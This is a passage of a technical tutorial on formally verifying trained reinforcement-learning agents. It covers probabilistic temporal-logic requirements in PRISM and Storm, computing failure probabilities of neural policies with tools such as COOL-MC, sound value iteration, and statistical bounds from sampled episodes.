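The first and third rows are equivalent, because a run stays out of lava forever exactly when it never enters lava. Replacing the limit with `=?` makes PRISM compute the probability. If a model has several initial states, such as one for each position of the gap in Lava Gap, PRISM returns the range of values across them. A requirement with a limit is then true only if it holds for every initial state.

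A safety requirement with a short deadline can allow a large risk over a longer run. Pranger and Könighofer illustrate their software with a 15-step property and a threshold of 0.05. If an agent runs a 5% risk in every stretch of 15 steps, its risk over 90 steps is $1 - 0.95^6$, or about 26%.

#### The key before the door

Requirements about order are easy to get wrong. Suppose the agent has to pick up a key before it reaches a door. The formula `!"door" U "key"` requires the agent not to reach the door until it has the key. But "until" (`U`) also requires the second event to happen, so an agent that never picks up the key violates the formula even if it never reaches the door.

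The *weak until*, written `W`, does not require its second condition to ever become true. The formula `!"door" W "key"` is also true if the agent never gets the key, as long as it never reaches the door either.

Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a catalogue of ready-made formulas, gives a third way to require that one event does not occur before another. For the key and the door, the formula is `(F "key") => (!"door" U "key")`, which means that if the agent ever picks up the key, it was not at the door before then. The formula does not restrict an agent that never picks up the key.

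| What the agent does | Until | Weak until | Catalogue pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the key, then reaches the door | true | true | true |
| Reaches the door, then gets the key | false | false | false |
| Reaches the door, never gets the key | false | false | true |
| Does neither | false | true | true |

The requirement should forbid the case in the third row, so the catalogue's pattern is the wrong choice here. The weak until is right if the requirement concerns only the order of events, and the ordinary until is right if the agent must also find the key.

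#### Combining conditions

Brackets can change the meaning of a requirement that combines several events. PRISM reads `F "key" & "goal"` as "at some moment, the agent has the key and is at the goal". The formula `(F "key") & (F "goal")` only requires the agent to have the key at some moment and be at the goal at some moment, in either order.

Strictly speaking, PCTL doesn't allow the second formula inside a single probability. In the PCTL grammar given by Gross and Spieker, each probability applies to one simple condition, and longer requirements are written by nesting one probability inside another. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) lets the writer combine conditions on a run freely. PRISM supports both logics.

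An LTL-style requirement and a nested one can give different results for the same agent. Suppose the agent always picks up the key exactly once, and the label `"pickup"` marks only the state it is in at that moment. Half the time it picks up the key in a state from which it reaches the goal with probability 1, and half the time in a state from which it reaches the goal with probability 0.8. The probability that it picks up the key and later reaches the goal is 0.9, so the LTL-style requirement `P>=0.9 [ F ("pickup" & (F "goal")) ]` is true. The nested requirement `P>=0.9 [ F ("pickup" & P>=0.9 [ F "goal" ]) ]` is false, because the agent must, with probability at least 0.9, pick up the key in a state from which its chance of reaching the goal is at least 0.9, and it does so only half the time.

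### The best policy, the worst policy and the trained one

Because probabilities in an MDP depend on the policy, a query has to specify which policy it is about. `Pmin=?` asks for the lowest probability that any policy can achieve, and `Pmax=?` for the highest:

$$P^{\min}(\varphi) = \min_{\pi} P^{\pi}(\varphi), \qquad P^{\max}(\varphi) = \max_{\pi} P^{\pi}(\varphi)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the condition on the run and $P^{\pi}(\varphi)$ is its probability when the agent follows policy $\pi$. In the three-by-three room, the answers are easy to work out by hand:

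| Query | Answer | A policy that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| `Pmin=? [ F "lava" ]` | 0 | stay in the starting cell |
| `Pmax=? [ F "lava" ]` | 1 | walk into the lava on purpose |
| `Pmax=? [ !"lava" U<=8 "goal" ]` | 0.9 | go straight across the slippery tile |
| `Pmax=? [ !"lava" U<=9 "goal" ]` | 1 | go around the lava |

The detour along the other three sides of the room takes nine steps (six moves and three turns). Allowing one extra step therefore raises the best possible success probability from 0.9 to 1.

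PRISM's manual explains that a limit without `min` or `max`, such as `P<=0.01 [ F "lava" ]`, is true on an MDP only if it holds for *every* policy. This limit is therefore false in the three-by-three room and in any other room where an agent could deliberately walk into lava. Computing `Pmin` shows whether a safe policy exists. To check whether a particular trained agent is safe, one fixes its policy and then checks the resulting Markov chain.

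A trained agent's result always lies between the minimum and maximum probabilities. In the grid with two moving obstacles, where the trained agent's collision probability was 0.84, Gross and Spieker got 1.0 when they left the policy out. This must be the maximum, since it is higher than the trained agent's result. It means a reckless agent could always crash, but we would need the minimum to know how much of the 0.84 a better agent could have avoided.

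### When another player chooses too

In a stochastic game, the agent isn't the only one making choices, so the query also has to state who is on which side. Pranger and colleagues describe how Tempest divides the players into two competing coalitions, with exactly one player choosing in each state. The requirement names the agent's coalition in double angle brackets. For a room with a patrolling adversary, Pranger and Könighofer write it as

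```
<<agent>> Pmin=? [ F "AgentCaught" ]
```

The agent tries to make the probability of being caught as low as possible, and the adversary tries to make it as high as possible:

$$\min_{\pi_{\text{agent}}}\ \max_{\pi_{\text{adversary}}}\ P(\text{agent is ever caught})$$

The language for such requirements, rPATL, extends PCTL with these coalitions.

The worst case can be far from the average, and it depends on who moves first. Suppose the agent must leave through one of two exits and a guard can cover only one. If the agent commits to an exit first and the guard then picks one at random, the guard catches it half the time. A hostile guard that sees the agent's choice always catches it. If the guard must commit first and the agent can see where it stands, the agent always gets away.

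A low worst-case probability is strong evidence of safety because it also covers every less hostile way the other player might behave, but a high one is much weaker evidence of danger. For example, the adversary in Pranger and Könighofer's room follows a fixed patrol route, so the risk it poses could be much lower than the risk computed for an adversary that may hunt the agent. The balls in Dynamic Obstacles move randomly, so an MDP with random moves gives the actual probability, while a game gives an upper bound.

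### Safety through inaction

An agent that never moves satisfies `P>=1 [ G !"lava" ]`. It stays in the starting cell, which contains no lava, so "not in lava" holds at every moment with probability 1. A result of 0 for `Pmin=? [ F "lava" ]` therefore provides almost no evidence about a MiniGrid lava room, because the result is 0 whether or not a safe path to the goal exists.

Standing still isn't always safe, because a ball or an adversary may come to the agent, or a tilted tile in MiniGridSafe may slide the agent somewhere it didn't choose. A minimum of 0 is therefore somewhat informative in rooms with these hazards.

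The conflict between safety and progress is easy to produce, and TU Graz's *Model Checking SS25 Assignment 11* (2025) uses it as an exercise. Students add lava to a MiniGridSafe room and use a shield, a component that blocks actions it rates as too risky. They first choose a time horizon and a risk threshold that make the shield keep the agent from ever reaching the goal. Then they find settings that keep the agent out of the lava.

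A requirement for safety therefore needs a second one for completing the task. The formula `P>=0.95 [ !"lava" U<=100 "goal" ]` covers both at once, but it treats every failure alike. One agent might reach the goal in 95% of episodes and run out of time in the rest, while another reaches it in 95% and dies in the rest. Both score 0.95. Two separate lines tell them apart:

```
P<=0.01 [ F<=100 "lava" ]
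P>=0.95 [ F<=100 "goal" ]
```

The first agent satisfies both lines, and the second agent fails the first line. A single policy has to satisfy both. If the model checker finds one policy that never touches lava and another that always reaches the goal, it hasn't yet found one that does both.

### What a formula can state that a reward cannot

Gross and Spieker argue that rewards lack the expressiveness to encode complex safety requirements. The three-by-three room shows where the difficulty lies. Let the agent receive 1 at the goal and nothing for lava, and let each step of delay multiply the reward by a discount factor γ. The straight route takes two steps and succeeds with probability 0.9, while the detour takes nine and always succeeds. The straight route has the higher expected reward whenever

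$$0.9\,\gamma^{2} > \gamma^{9}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \gamma < 0.9^{1/7} \approx 0.985$$

A perfectly trained agent takes the detour when γ = 0.99, but when γ = 0.98 it takes the straight route, with a 10% risk of lava. A penalty of −1 for lava would lower the discount factor above which it takes the detour to about 0.969, and a different penalty or room would change that threshold. The requirement `P<=0.01 [ F "lava" ]` rules out the straight route whatever the discount factor.

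Discounting also makes late accidents count for less. With γ = 0.99, a fall into lava after 200 steps weighs about 13% as much as an immediate one. An agent that always falls in after 200 steps therefore receives about the same expected penalty as one that falls in immediately in 13% of episodes and never in the others, even though its probability of ever entering lava is 1 rather than 0.13.

A reward can also represent the probability of harm. If the agent receives 1 the first time it enters lava and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, its expected total reward equals the probability of ever entering lava. This no longer holds if rewards are discounted or if harm and progress are added into one number. Two PCTL formulas keep harm and progress separate, and so would two rewards with a limit on one of them.

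A rule about the past, such as "key before door", can't be written as a reward that depends only on the current state and action if the state doesn't record whether the agent has ever had the key. Recording what the agent is carrying isn't enough, since the agent may have dropped the key on the way. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) notes that researchers use temporal logic to define such non-Markovian goals for reinforcement learning, and that LTL formulas translate efficiently into automata, small machines that track what has happened so far. For the key, the automaton is one extra variable that switches from false to true at the first pickup and stays true. Adding this variable to the state lets an ordinary reward depend on it, but can as much as double the number of states.

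Rewards express matters of degree, such as reaching the goal sooner or using less energy, more naturally than PCTL does. A PCTL formula can only set a deadline, so if the deadline is 100 steps, arriving in 20 steps and arriving in 99 both satisfy the formula equally. PRISM therefore also lets the modeler attach numbers to states and transitions and ask for expected totals, such as the expected time or number of failures.

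## How is the failure probability of a trained agent computed?

A model checker works on states and transition probabilities, so it can't take a neural network as input. A program therefore runs the network on each state and records the network's choices as the transition probabilities of a Markov chain. Solving a set of linear equations, one for each state, then gives the failure probability.

### A slippery strip beside lava

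An agent starts on a dry cell. Three slippery cells in a row lie between it and the goal, with lava alongside them. On a slippery cell, each attempt to move forward succeeds with probability 0.8, leaves the agent in place with probability 0.1 and drops it into the lava with probability 0.1. From the dry cell, the agent can also take a risk-free detour to the goal, which counts as a single action to keep the example small.

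On the dry cell, the trained policy steps onto the strip half the time and takes the detour the other half. On the slippery cells, it always moves forward.

### Building the chain

The program begins with the initial state and repeats four steps until it finds no new states:

1. Pick a state that still needs processing, convert it into the network's input format, and run the network to get the probability of each action.
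2. For every action with a probability above zero, look up the possible next states in the model.
3. Multiply the probability of each outcome by the probability of the action. If several actions lead to the same next state, add up the products.
4. Put any new states on the list of states to process.

The third step gives $\text{Tr}_{\text{chain}}(s, s')$, the probability that the chain moves from state $s$ to state $s'$.

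On the dry cell, the policy picks "forward" with probability 0.5, and this action always succeeds there. The chain therefore moves to the first slippery cell with probability 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The complete chain has six states:

| State | Next states |
|---|---|
| Dry cell | first slippery cell (0.5), goal (0.5) |
| First slippery cell | middle slippery cell (0.8), same cell (0.1), lava (0.1) |
| Middle slippery cell | last slippery cell (0.8), same cell (0.1), lava (0.1) |
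| Last slippery cell | goal (0.8), same cell (0.1), lava (0.1) |
| Lava | lava (1) |
| Goal | goal (1) |

The chain leaves out states of the room that this policy never reaches, such as the agent standing on the strip and facing the lava. The program also doesn't need to explore what happens after the agent enters the lava, because the run has already failed.

The size of this reduction depends on the policy. A deterministic policy allows one action per state, which often makes most of the model unreachable. A stochastic network typically gives every action a nonzero probability, so the chain must include every state those actions can lead to.

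The program needs only the network's outputs, so it works with any number of layers and neurons, though a larger network takes longer to run. The same construction also works for other kinds of policies. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to language models that choose actions, and *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) applies it to policies for quantum computers. The policy must be memoryless, meaning that it chooses each action based only on the current state.

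### One equation for each state

Let $x_s$ be the probability that the agent ever enters lava if it starts in state $s$. These probabilities satisfy

$$x_s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is a lava state} \\ 0 & \text{if no path leads from } s \text{ to lava} \\ \sum_{s'} \text{Tr}_{\text{chain}}(s, s')\, x_{s'} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The last line means that the risk in a state is the average of the risks in the possible next states, weighted by how likely each one is. For the three slippery cells, numbered in the order in which the agent crosses them, this gives

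$$\begin{aligned} x_3 &= 0.1 + 0.1\,x_3 \\ x_2 &= 0.1 + 0.1\,x_2 + 0.8\,x_3 \\ x_1 &= 0.1 + 0.1\,x_1 + 0.8\,x_2 \end{aligned}$$

The equation for $x_3$ has no term for the goal because the risk there is zero. Its solution is 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, or about 0.111. This is slightly more than the 0.1 risk of a single attempt because an agent that stays in place has to try again. Putting $x_3$ into the equation for $x_2$ gives $x_2$ = 0.210, and putting that into the equation for $x_1$ gives $x_1$ = 0.298.

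A shorter calculation gives the same result. The agent gets past each slippery cell with probability 8/9, so its probability of failing at one of the three is $1 - (8/9)^3$, or about 0.298. From the dry cell, it takes this risk only half the time, so the trained agent's failure probability is 0.5 × 0.298, or about 0.149.

The failure probability depends on where the policy makes its random choice. Suppose the agent always steps onto the strip, and the first slippery cell has a risk-free exit that the policy picks half the time. If the agent tries to move forward but stays in place, it gets another chance to pick the exit. The equation for this cell becomes $x_1 = 0.5\,(0.1 + 0.1\,x_1 + 0.8\,x_2)$, and the failure probability falls from 0.149 to 0.141.

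#### Why some states must be set to zero first

An agent that spins forever on a dry cell has failure probability 0, but the weighted-average equation alone doesn't determine this. If the chain had only one state for the agent, the equation would be $x = x$, which is true of any number.

Model checkers therefore first search the chain for states from which no path leads to lava and set their failure probability to 0. This search depends only on which transitions are possible, not how likely they are, so the zeros are exact. The remaining equations then have exactly one solution.

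### Value iteration

Solving the equations one at a time works for the strip because the agent never moves back. In most grid worlds, the agent can return to earlier cells, so the program has to solve many equations together. Model checkers often use *value iteration*, a method that approaches the solution in rounds.

It starts with a value of 1 for lava and 0 for every other state. In each round, the program puts the current values into the right-hand sides of the equations to get new ones. For the first slippery cell, the first two rounds give 0.1 and 0.19. After two rounds the middle cell also has a value of 0.19, so the third round gives

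$$0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.19 + 0.8 \times 0.19 = 0.271$$

After $k$ rounds, the value of a state is the probability of entering lava within $k$ steps. An agent that starts on the first slippery cell therefore enters lava within three steps with probability 0.271. This is less than 0.298 because the agent may still be on the strip after three steps.

A requirement with a deadline of 100 steps takes 100 rounds of computation, and the result is exact apart from rounding. A deadline is natural in MiniGrid because episodes have a step limit, and it removes the need for a separate stopping rule.

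To find the safest possible policy when none is given, the model checker uses almost the same procedure, but in each round it computes the weighted average for every available action and keeps the lowest.

### Why the stopping rule must be sound

Without a deadline, the values keep rising toward the true probability but usually never reach it exactly. The common rule is to stop when a round changes the values by less than some threshold. PRISM's default threshold is a relative change of $10^{-6}$.

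In value iteration, the values can change very little in a round while they are still far from the solution. Suppose an agent is stuck on a patch of ice. Each attempt to leave has a one in two million chance of reaching safety and the same chance of sliding into lava; otherwise the agent stays where it is. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the true probability of ending in lava is 0.5. The first round raises the value from 0 to 0.0000005. A program that stops when the absolute change is below $10^{-6}$ therefore stops after this round and reports almost no risk. If it applies the same threshold to the relative change, it continues for about 693,000 rounds but still stops at roughly 0.25.

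This happens with real software too. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) reports results from PRISM and Storm on a small MDP where the correct probability was 0.75. With a threshold of $10^{-6}$, both programs returned 0.7248. Lowering the threshold to $10^{-8}$ gave 0.7497, but still with no guarantee of accuracy.

Stopping the iteration early is particularly bad for safety because the values approach the true probabilities from below. The computed probability of reaching lava is then too low, so a dangerous agent may pass. The same error in the probability of reaching the goal makes the agent look worse than it is.

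A stopping rule is *sound* if it guarantees that the answer is within the stated error of the truth. *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023) notes that no such rule for these probabilities was known until a few years earlier, and that model checkers had used a best-effort rule without guarantees. The solution was to compute an upper bound as well. This method, called *interval iteration*, runs value iteration twice, once from 0 and once from 1, and stops when the two results are close enough. For the first slippery cell, it gives these bounds:

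| Rounds | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.488 |
| 4 | 0.293 | 0.334 |
| 5 | 0.297 | 0.304 |
| 6 | 0.2976 | 0.2986 |

The bounds can show whether the agent satisfies a requirement before they meet. If the requirement allows a risk of at most 0.25, three rounds are enough to show that the agent violates it, because the lower bound is already 0.271. If it allows 0.30, six rounds are enough to show that the agent satisfies it.

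A guarantee can take many more rounds. Interval iteration needed about 300,000 rounds on Quatmann and Katoen's small MDP. They developed *sound value iteration*, which derives the lower and upper bounds from the probability of having reached the target within $k$ steps and the probability that the outcome is still undecided after $k$ steps. It was about 20% faster than interval iteration on average on their benchmarks.

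*Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) describes a method that first runs ordinary value iteration, then guesses an upper bound slightly above the result and checks whether the guess is valid. If it isn't, the method continues iterating with a stricter threshold and tries again. Volk and colleagues compared this with ordinary value iteration on a board game with about 22,500 states. The optimistic method took 0.018 seconds and the ordinary one 0.015, and their answers matched to six decimal places. Since the difference in time is so small, there is little reason to do without the guaranteed bound for a model of this size.

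Papers on verifying trained agents often call the computed probability exact. Gross more carefully describes Storm's result as correct up to a small numerical error, which is accurate only if the stopping rule is sound. The distinction hardly matters when an agent's risk is 0.84 and the limit is 0.01, but it does when the risk is close to the limit or the agent can take a very long time to succeed or fail.

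### COOL-MC

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) is an open-source tool that carries out this procedure. It connects Storm to OpenAI Gym, a standard interface between learning agents and their environments. While building the model, Storm calls a function that runs the network on each state it reaches, and then follows only the action the network picks.

One of Gross and colleagues' examples is Frozen Lake, a small grid where an agent has to reach a Frisbee without falling into holes in the ice. A move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time, and otherwise the agent slides to one side. They trained an agent for 100,000 episodes and computed a probability of 0.18 that it falls into a hole.

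Because the equations give a value for every state, they also showed where the risk came from, which a single average over test episodes would not have done. The agent fell in from only one cell. It always reached a certain later cell safely, but if it then slid in the wrong direction, its chance of reaching the Frisbee dropped to 0.76.

In their largest example, an agent has to avoid two moving obstacles on a square grid. On a 10 by 10 grid, the model without a policy had about 119 million transitions, too many for Storm on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. Applying the trained policy left a Markov chain with 29 million transitions, which Storm could check. Building the chain took 52 minutes and solving it took 4. The expected time until a collision was about 471 steps. Because this number is finite, the agent is certain to collide eventually, so computing the probability of ever colliding would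 have been uninformative.

#### Matching the network to the model

Gross and colleagues trained the Frozen Lake agent in OpenAI Gym but verified it on a separate PRISM model of the same lake. The tool doesn't check that the model matches the Gym environment. If the model lists the agent's row before its column and the network was trained on the opposite order, the tool still computes a probability, but for an agent that mistakes its row for its column and vice versa.

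The network may also pick an action that the model doesn't allow in the current state. COOL-MC then takes the first available action in alphabetical order, as Gross explains. This could give wrong results for a MiniGrid agent. In MiniGrid, an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is and uses up a step. If the modeler leaves out the command for walking into a wall, COOL-MC replaces "forward" with another action, perhaps "left". An agent that would be stuck at the wall until time runs out in MiniGrid then turns and walks on in the model, possibly to the goal or into lava. The modeler can avoid this by writing a command that leaves the agent in place when it walks into a wall.

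### Gross and Spieker's experiments with stochastic policies

The 2022 version of COOL-MC checked stochastic policies by following only the most likely action in each state. Gross and Spieker introduced a method that includes every action the policy might take.

The shortcut can underestimate or overestimate the risk. If the agent beside the lava strip takes the detour with probability 0.51, the shortcut treats this most likely action as certain and gives a risk of 0. The true risk is 0.49 × 0.298, or about 0.146. If the agent takes the detour with probability 0.49 instead, the shortcut gives 0.298, but the true risk is about 0.152. A tiny change in the network can therefore move the shortcut's estimate from 0 to 0.298 while the true risk barely changes.

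To see how much this matters in practice, Gross and Spieker trained three agents with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used algorithm that produces stochastic policies. They were the road-crossing chicken (*Freeway*), the wall climber (*Crazy Climber*) and the agent that dodges two moving obstacles (*Avoidance*). For each agent, they compared the shortcut with the full policy and with a model that has no policy, where Storm computes the highest probability that any policy could reach:

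| Event | Actions included | States | Transitions | Probability | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: chicken reaches the other side | likeliest | 123 | 340 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| | full policy | 496 | 2,000 | 0.7 | 11 |
| | no policy | 496 | 2,800 | 1.0 | 0.06 |
| Freeway: chicken returns to its starting position | likeliest | 21 | 36 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| | full policy | 272 | 1,120 | 1.0 | 6 |
| | no policy | 272 | 1,552 | 1.0 | 0.07 |
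| Crazy Climber: player ever collides | likeliest | 8,192 | 32,768 | 0.0 | 146 |
| | full policy | 40,960 | 270,336 | 1.0 | 1,313 |
| | no policy | 40,960 | 385,024 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Avoidance: agent collides within 100 steps | likeliest | 625 | 8,698 | 0.84 | 1.5 |
| | full policy | 15,625 | 892,165 | 0.84 | 1,325 |
| | no policy | 15,625 | 1,529,185 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The shortcut gave the right answer in three of the four cases, and in Avoidance it was almost 900 times faster. In Crazy Climber, it gave 0.0 instead of 1.0, and nothing in its output distinguishes this case from the others.

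The property for Crazy Climber has no deadline, so the agent's failure probability of 1.0 doesn't mean that it plays badly. During training, it earned an average of 76 points per episode, at one point per level, so it often survived for a while. A property with a deadline would have shown how long.

With the full policy, every chain had as many states as the model without a policy, so leaving out unreachable states did not reduce the number of states in these experiments. The chains did have fewer transitions, which may be partly because the probabilities of different actions that lead to the same state are added together.

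The long running times come from applying the policy. Storm built and checked the whole Avoidance model in 2 seconds without the policy, but the version with the full policy took 22 minutes. Gross and Spieker report that solving the equations took a negligible share of the time.

The computed probability for Freeway can also be compared with training results. The chicken earns 1 for crossing the road and 0 if a car hits it, so its average reward estimates its probability of crossing. Over 100 training episodes the average was 0.78, while the computed probability was 0.7. Chance could explain much of this gap, since an estimate from 100 episodes is typically off by about 0.05. The policy was also still changing during training, which may have contributed.

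All three environments are PRISM models, not MiniGrid tasks. The networks were trained on the states of these models, so Gross and Spieker didn't have to translate between a simulator and a model. The only change to the method for a MiniGrid agent would be to add a function that converts each state of the model into the 7 by 7 view the network expects. Such a function exists for a fixed lava room, because the agent's cell and direction determine what it sees.

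### A policy for ordering blood platelets

Gross (2026) applied the COOL-MC tool to an agent that orders platelets, a blood component, for a regional blood bank. Platelets expire after about five days, so ordering too many wastes them and ordering too few can leave patients without treatment. The model tracks the day of the week, pending orders and the age of the platelets in stock, and demand is random.

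The full model has 1,684,220 states, but only 5,209 were relevant to the question and reachable under the trained policy. The probability of running out of platelets within 200 steps was 2.9%. The model uses two steps per day, one for the order and one for the demand, so 200 steps are 100 days. If the risk stays constant, that is roughly 10% per year.

The 2.9% applies only to an agent that always takes the same action in a given state. Gross trained the agent with PPO, which learns a probability for each action, but the construction uses only one action per state. Crazy Climber shows that the result could be very different if the blood bank agent sampled its actions from its full policy.

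The full model was still small enough for Storm to check without a policy. The lowest possible probability of running out was about 3 in 10 billion, so almost all of the agent's 2.9% comes from its own choices. The lowest possible probability of a completely full inventory was 0, compared with 1.1% for the agent. A single policy may not be able to reach both minimums, since ordering more lowers one risk and raises the other. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) also covers a model that is small enough to check in full. In such cases, comparing the trained agent with the best possible policy takes little computation and shows how much the agent could improve.

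The chain can also show how failures happen. Gross computed a 1.5% probability that the stock runs out without first falling below five units (one unit is four platelet pools). These cases make up about half of all shortages, and an alarm set at five units would miss them.

Changing the policy and rebuilding the chain shows which decisions matter. The agent ordered 14 units in 11.8% of the reachable states. When Gross changed all of these orders to 6 units, the probability of running out fell only from 2.90% to 2.87%. But when he removed the network's information about the freshest platelets, the probability rose more than tenfold.

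Small changes to a network can also break a requirement. In Gross's experiments with policies written by language models, a language model edited one network to bring it closer to a list of optimal actions. The edited network agreed with the list in 98.4% of the states, but its actions in the other states were enough to violate a safety requirement about fuel that the network had met before the edit. Only recomputing the probability revealed the violation.

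## How much can be established without examining every decision?

To compute an exact failure probability, a program has to run the network on every state the agent can reach. This takes too long if there are billions of states or if each run of the network is slow. It is faster to run a limited number of episodes and use statistics to bound the failure rate. A tester who has a model of the environment can also compute which decisions matter for safety and examine only those.

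### Bounds from sampled episodes

Suppose the agent completes $n$ independent test episodes and never enters the lava. If its true failure rate is $p$, this happens with probability $(1-p)^n$. An agent with a failure rate of 0.001 or more therefore passes the test with probability at most $0.999^n$. To keep this at or below 5%, the tester needs

$$0.999^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{that is,}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2994.2$$

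If an agent completes 2,995 episodes without a failure, we can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.001. This means that an agent with a failure rate of 0.001 or higher has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. But if nearly all the agents a company tests are that bad, most of the ones that pass may be too.

A single failure invalidates the claim. A tester who wants to allow for one failure needs about 4,740 episodes and has to decide this before the test starts, because extending the test only after a failure gives a bad agent a second chance to pass.

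Estimating a failure rate takes more episodes than showing that it is low. Let $X_i$ be 1 if episode $i$ ends in lava and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat p$ be the average of the $X_i$. For any $\lambda > 0$, Markov's inequality and the independence of the episodes give

$$P(\hat p - p \ge \varepsilon) \le e^{-\lambda n \varepsilon}\,\Big(E\big[e^{\lambda (X_1 - p)}\Big]\Big)^n \le e^{\,n(\lambda^2/8 - \lambda\varepsilon)}$$

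The last step uses a lemma by Hoeffding for variables that lie between 0 and 1. The bound is tightest at $\lambda = 4\varepsilon$, where it equals $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Underestimates obey the same bound, so adding the two gives Hoeffding's inequality:

$$P(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05. This requires $n \ge \ln 40 / (2 \times 0.01^2) \approx 18{,}444.4$, so at least 18,445 episodes are needed.

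| Claim at 95% confidence | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Failure rate below 0.01, after no failures | 299 |
| Failure rate below 0.001, after no failures | 2,995 |
| Failure rate below 0.0001, after no failures | 29,956 |
| Failure rate known to within 0.05 | 738 |
| Failure rate known to within 0.01 | 18,445 |
| Failure rate known to within 0.001 | 1,844,440 |

Ten times more precision requires ten times as many episodes in the upper half of the table and a hundred times as many in the lower half.

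Both bounds assume independent episodes, an assumption that is easy to violate in MiniGrid. In a fixed lava room with a deterministic policy and no added noise, every episode is the same, so 2,995 episodes provide no more evidence than one. If each episode has a new random layout, the bounds apply to layouts drawn in the same way.

### Statistical model checking

*Statistical model checking* estimates the probability of a precisely stated property by simulating episodes until a bound such as Hoeffding's guarantees the required accuracy. *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) applied it to neural policies. At each step, the simulator sends the current state to the network, takes the action it returns and draws the next state at random. At the end of the episode, it records whether the property held. The simulator never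 needs the whole state space in memory, and the number of episodes in Hoeffding's bound doesn't depend on the number of states.

Gros and colleagues tested the method on Racetrack, a pencil-and-paper game in which a car drives across a grid from a start line to a goal line. At each step, the driver can change the horizontal and vertical parts of the car's velocity by −1, 0 or 1. With probability 0.2 the change fails, as it might on a slippery road, and the car keeps its old velocity. Because the car has momentum, a bad decision can make a crash unavoidable several steps before it happens.

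The evaluation allowed an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, and up to 10,000 steps per episode. If the network picks an unavailable action, the simulator moves to a "stalled" state, so the mistake counts against the network. COOL-MC instead substitutes another action.

#### Where training episodes start

Gros and colleagues trained some networks with every episode beginning on the start line and others with episodes beginning anywhere on the map. They found that learning from random starts was much more effective and robust, even though the network has more situations to learn. On one map, the network that always began on the start line took about 17,000 episodes to reach the goal for the first time, and until then it received no positive reward. With random starts, the car sometimes began close to the goal and reached it soon after training started.

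The final training scores of two networks trained from different starting positions are not comparable. Episodes that begin near the goal are shorter, so discounting reduces the reward less, and the average score is higher even if the network drives no better. To compare the networks, a tester has to run both from the same starting positions.

#### MoGym and PyDSMC

MoGym is a toolbox that combines training with statistical model checking. *Artifact for the Tool Paper “MoGym”* describes how the user starts from a formal model in JANI, an exchange format for probabilistic models, and trains a neural network directly on it. Training and checking use the same model, so there can be no mismatch between the model and a separate simulator.

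In *PyDSMC*, Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues present a tool that needs no formal model and works with any environment that follows Gymnasium, the programming interface MiniGrid uses. One test case was an agent in MiniGrid's Dynamic Obstacles task with three moving balls and a limit of 144 steps. The agent reached the goal in 49% of episodes, and its estimated collision probability was 0.0. Episodes lasted 112 steps on average. Gros and colleagues concluded that the agent often stood still until time ran out, which neither the collision probability nor the average reward would have revealed alone.

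PyDSMC reported a confidence interval of [0.0; 0.0] for the collision probability, but this apparent certainty is an artifact of the method. The interval's width is proportional to the spread of the observed results, which is zero if no episode contains a collision. The estimate met PyDSMC's accuracy requirement after 1,000 episodes. For the same episodes, a *Clopper-Pearson interval*, which guarantees its stated confidence for any true probability, would have ranged from 0 to about 0.37%.

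The evaluation covered several properties at once, and the slowest to estimate needed 249,000 episodes. If none of those episodes contained a collision, the upper limit on the collision rate is about 0.0015%, so collisions were probably very rare. The zero-width interval would have been the same after ten episodes. Gros and colleagues recommend guaranteed methods for safety-critical uses, and PyDSMC includes them, but the user has to switch them on. In their experiments, Clopper-Pearson intervals needed about twice as many episodes as the default.

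They also show why a tester needs fresh episodes rather than training scores. They ran separate evaluation episodes throughout the training of an agent in MiniGridSafe, and the average training reward was mostly outside the evaluation's confidence interval. The agent also performed substantially worse when its training score peaked than at its true best, so a developer who picks the version with the highest training score may deploy a poor one.

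### Testing until the answer is clear

A tester can also update the confidence after every episode and stop once it is high enough. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) does this with Bayesian statistics. Before the test, every success probability between 0 and 1 is treated as equally plausible. After $s$ safe episodes and $v$ unsafe ones, the success probability has a Beta distribution with parameters $s+1$ and $v+1$. The confidence that the agent meets a required success probability $r$ is the share of this distribution above $r$.

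If no episode fails, this share is $1 - r^{s+1}$. For a required success probability of 0.999, it reaches 95% after 2,994 episodes, one fewer than in the calculation above.

Belzner and Wirsing's procedure also rejects an agent once the confidence that it *violates* the requirement is high enough. With these numbers, it would reject every agent after one episode, even if the episode was safe. This is because the procedure starts by assuming only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the agent's success probability is above 0.999. A single safe episode raises that chance to about two in a thousand, which still leaves 99.8% confidence that the agent violates the requirement. For strict requirements, a tester would need a different starting assumption or a rule that delays rejection.

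Testing many policies makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes by chance. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) trains a policy, tests it on random scenarios, adds any failures to the training scenarios and repeats until a policy passes. The goal is 99% confidence that the passing policy fails in at most 1% of scenarios. For one policy tested once, 459 scenarios without a failure would be enough. But if 50 unsafe policies each have a 1% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. *SMC-ES* required well over 1,000 consecutive scenarios without a failure. A policy that fails in 1% of scenarios has only about a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000 in a row, so the chance that at least one of 50 such policies does so is about 0.2%.

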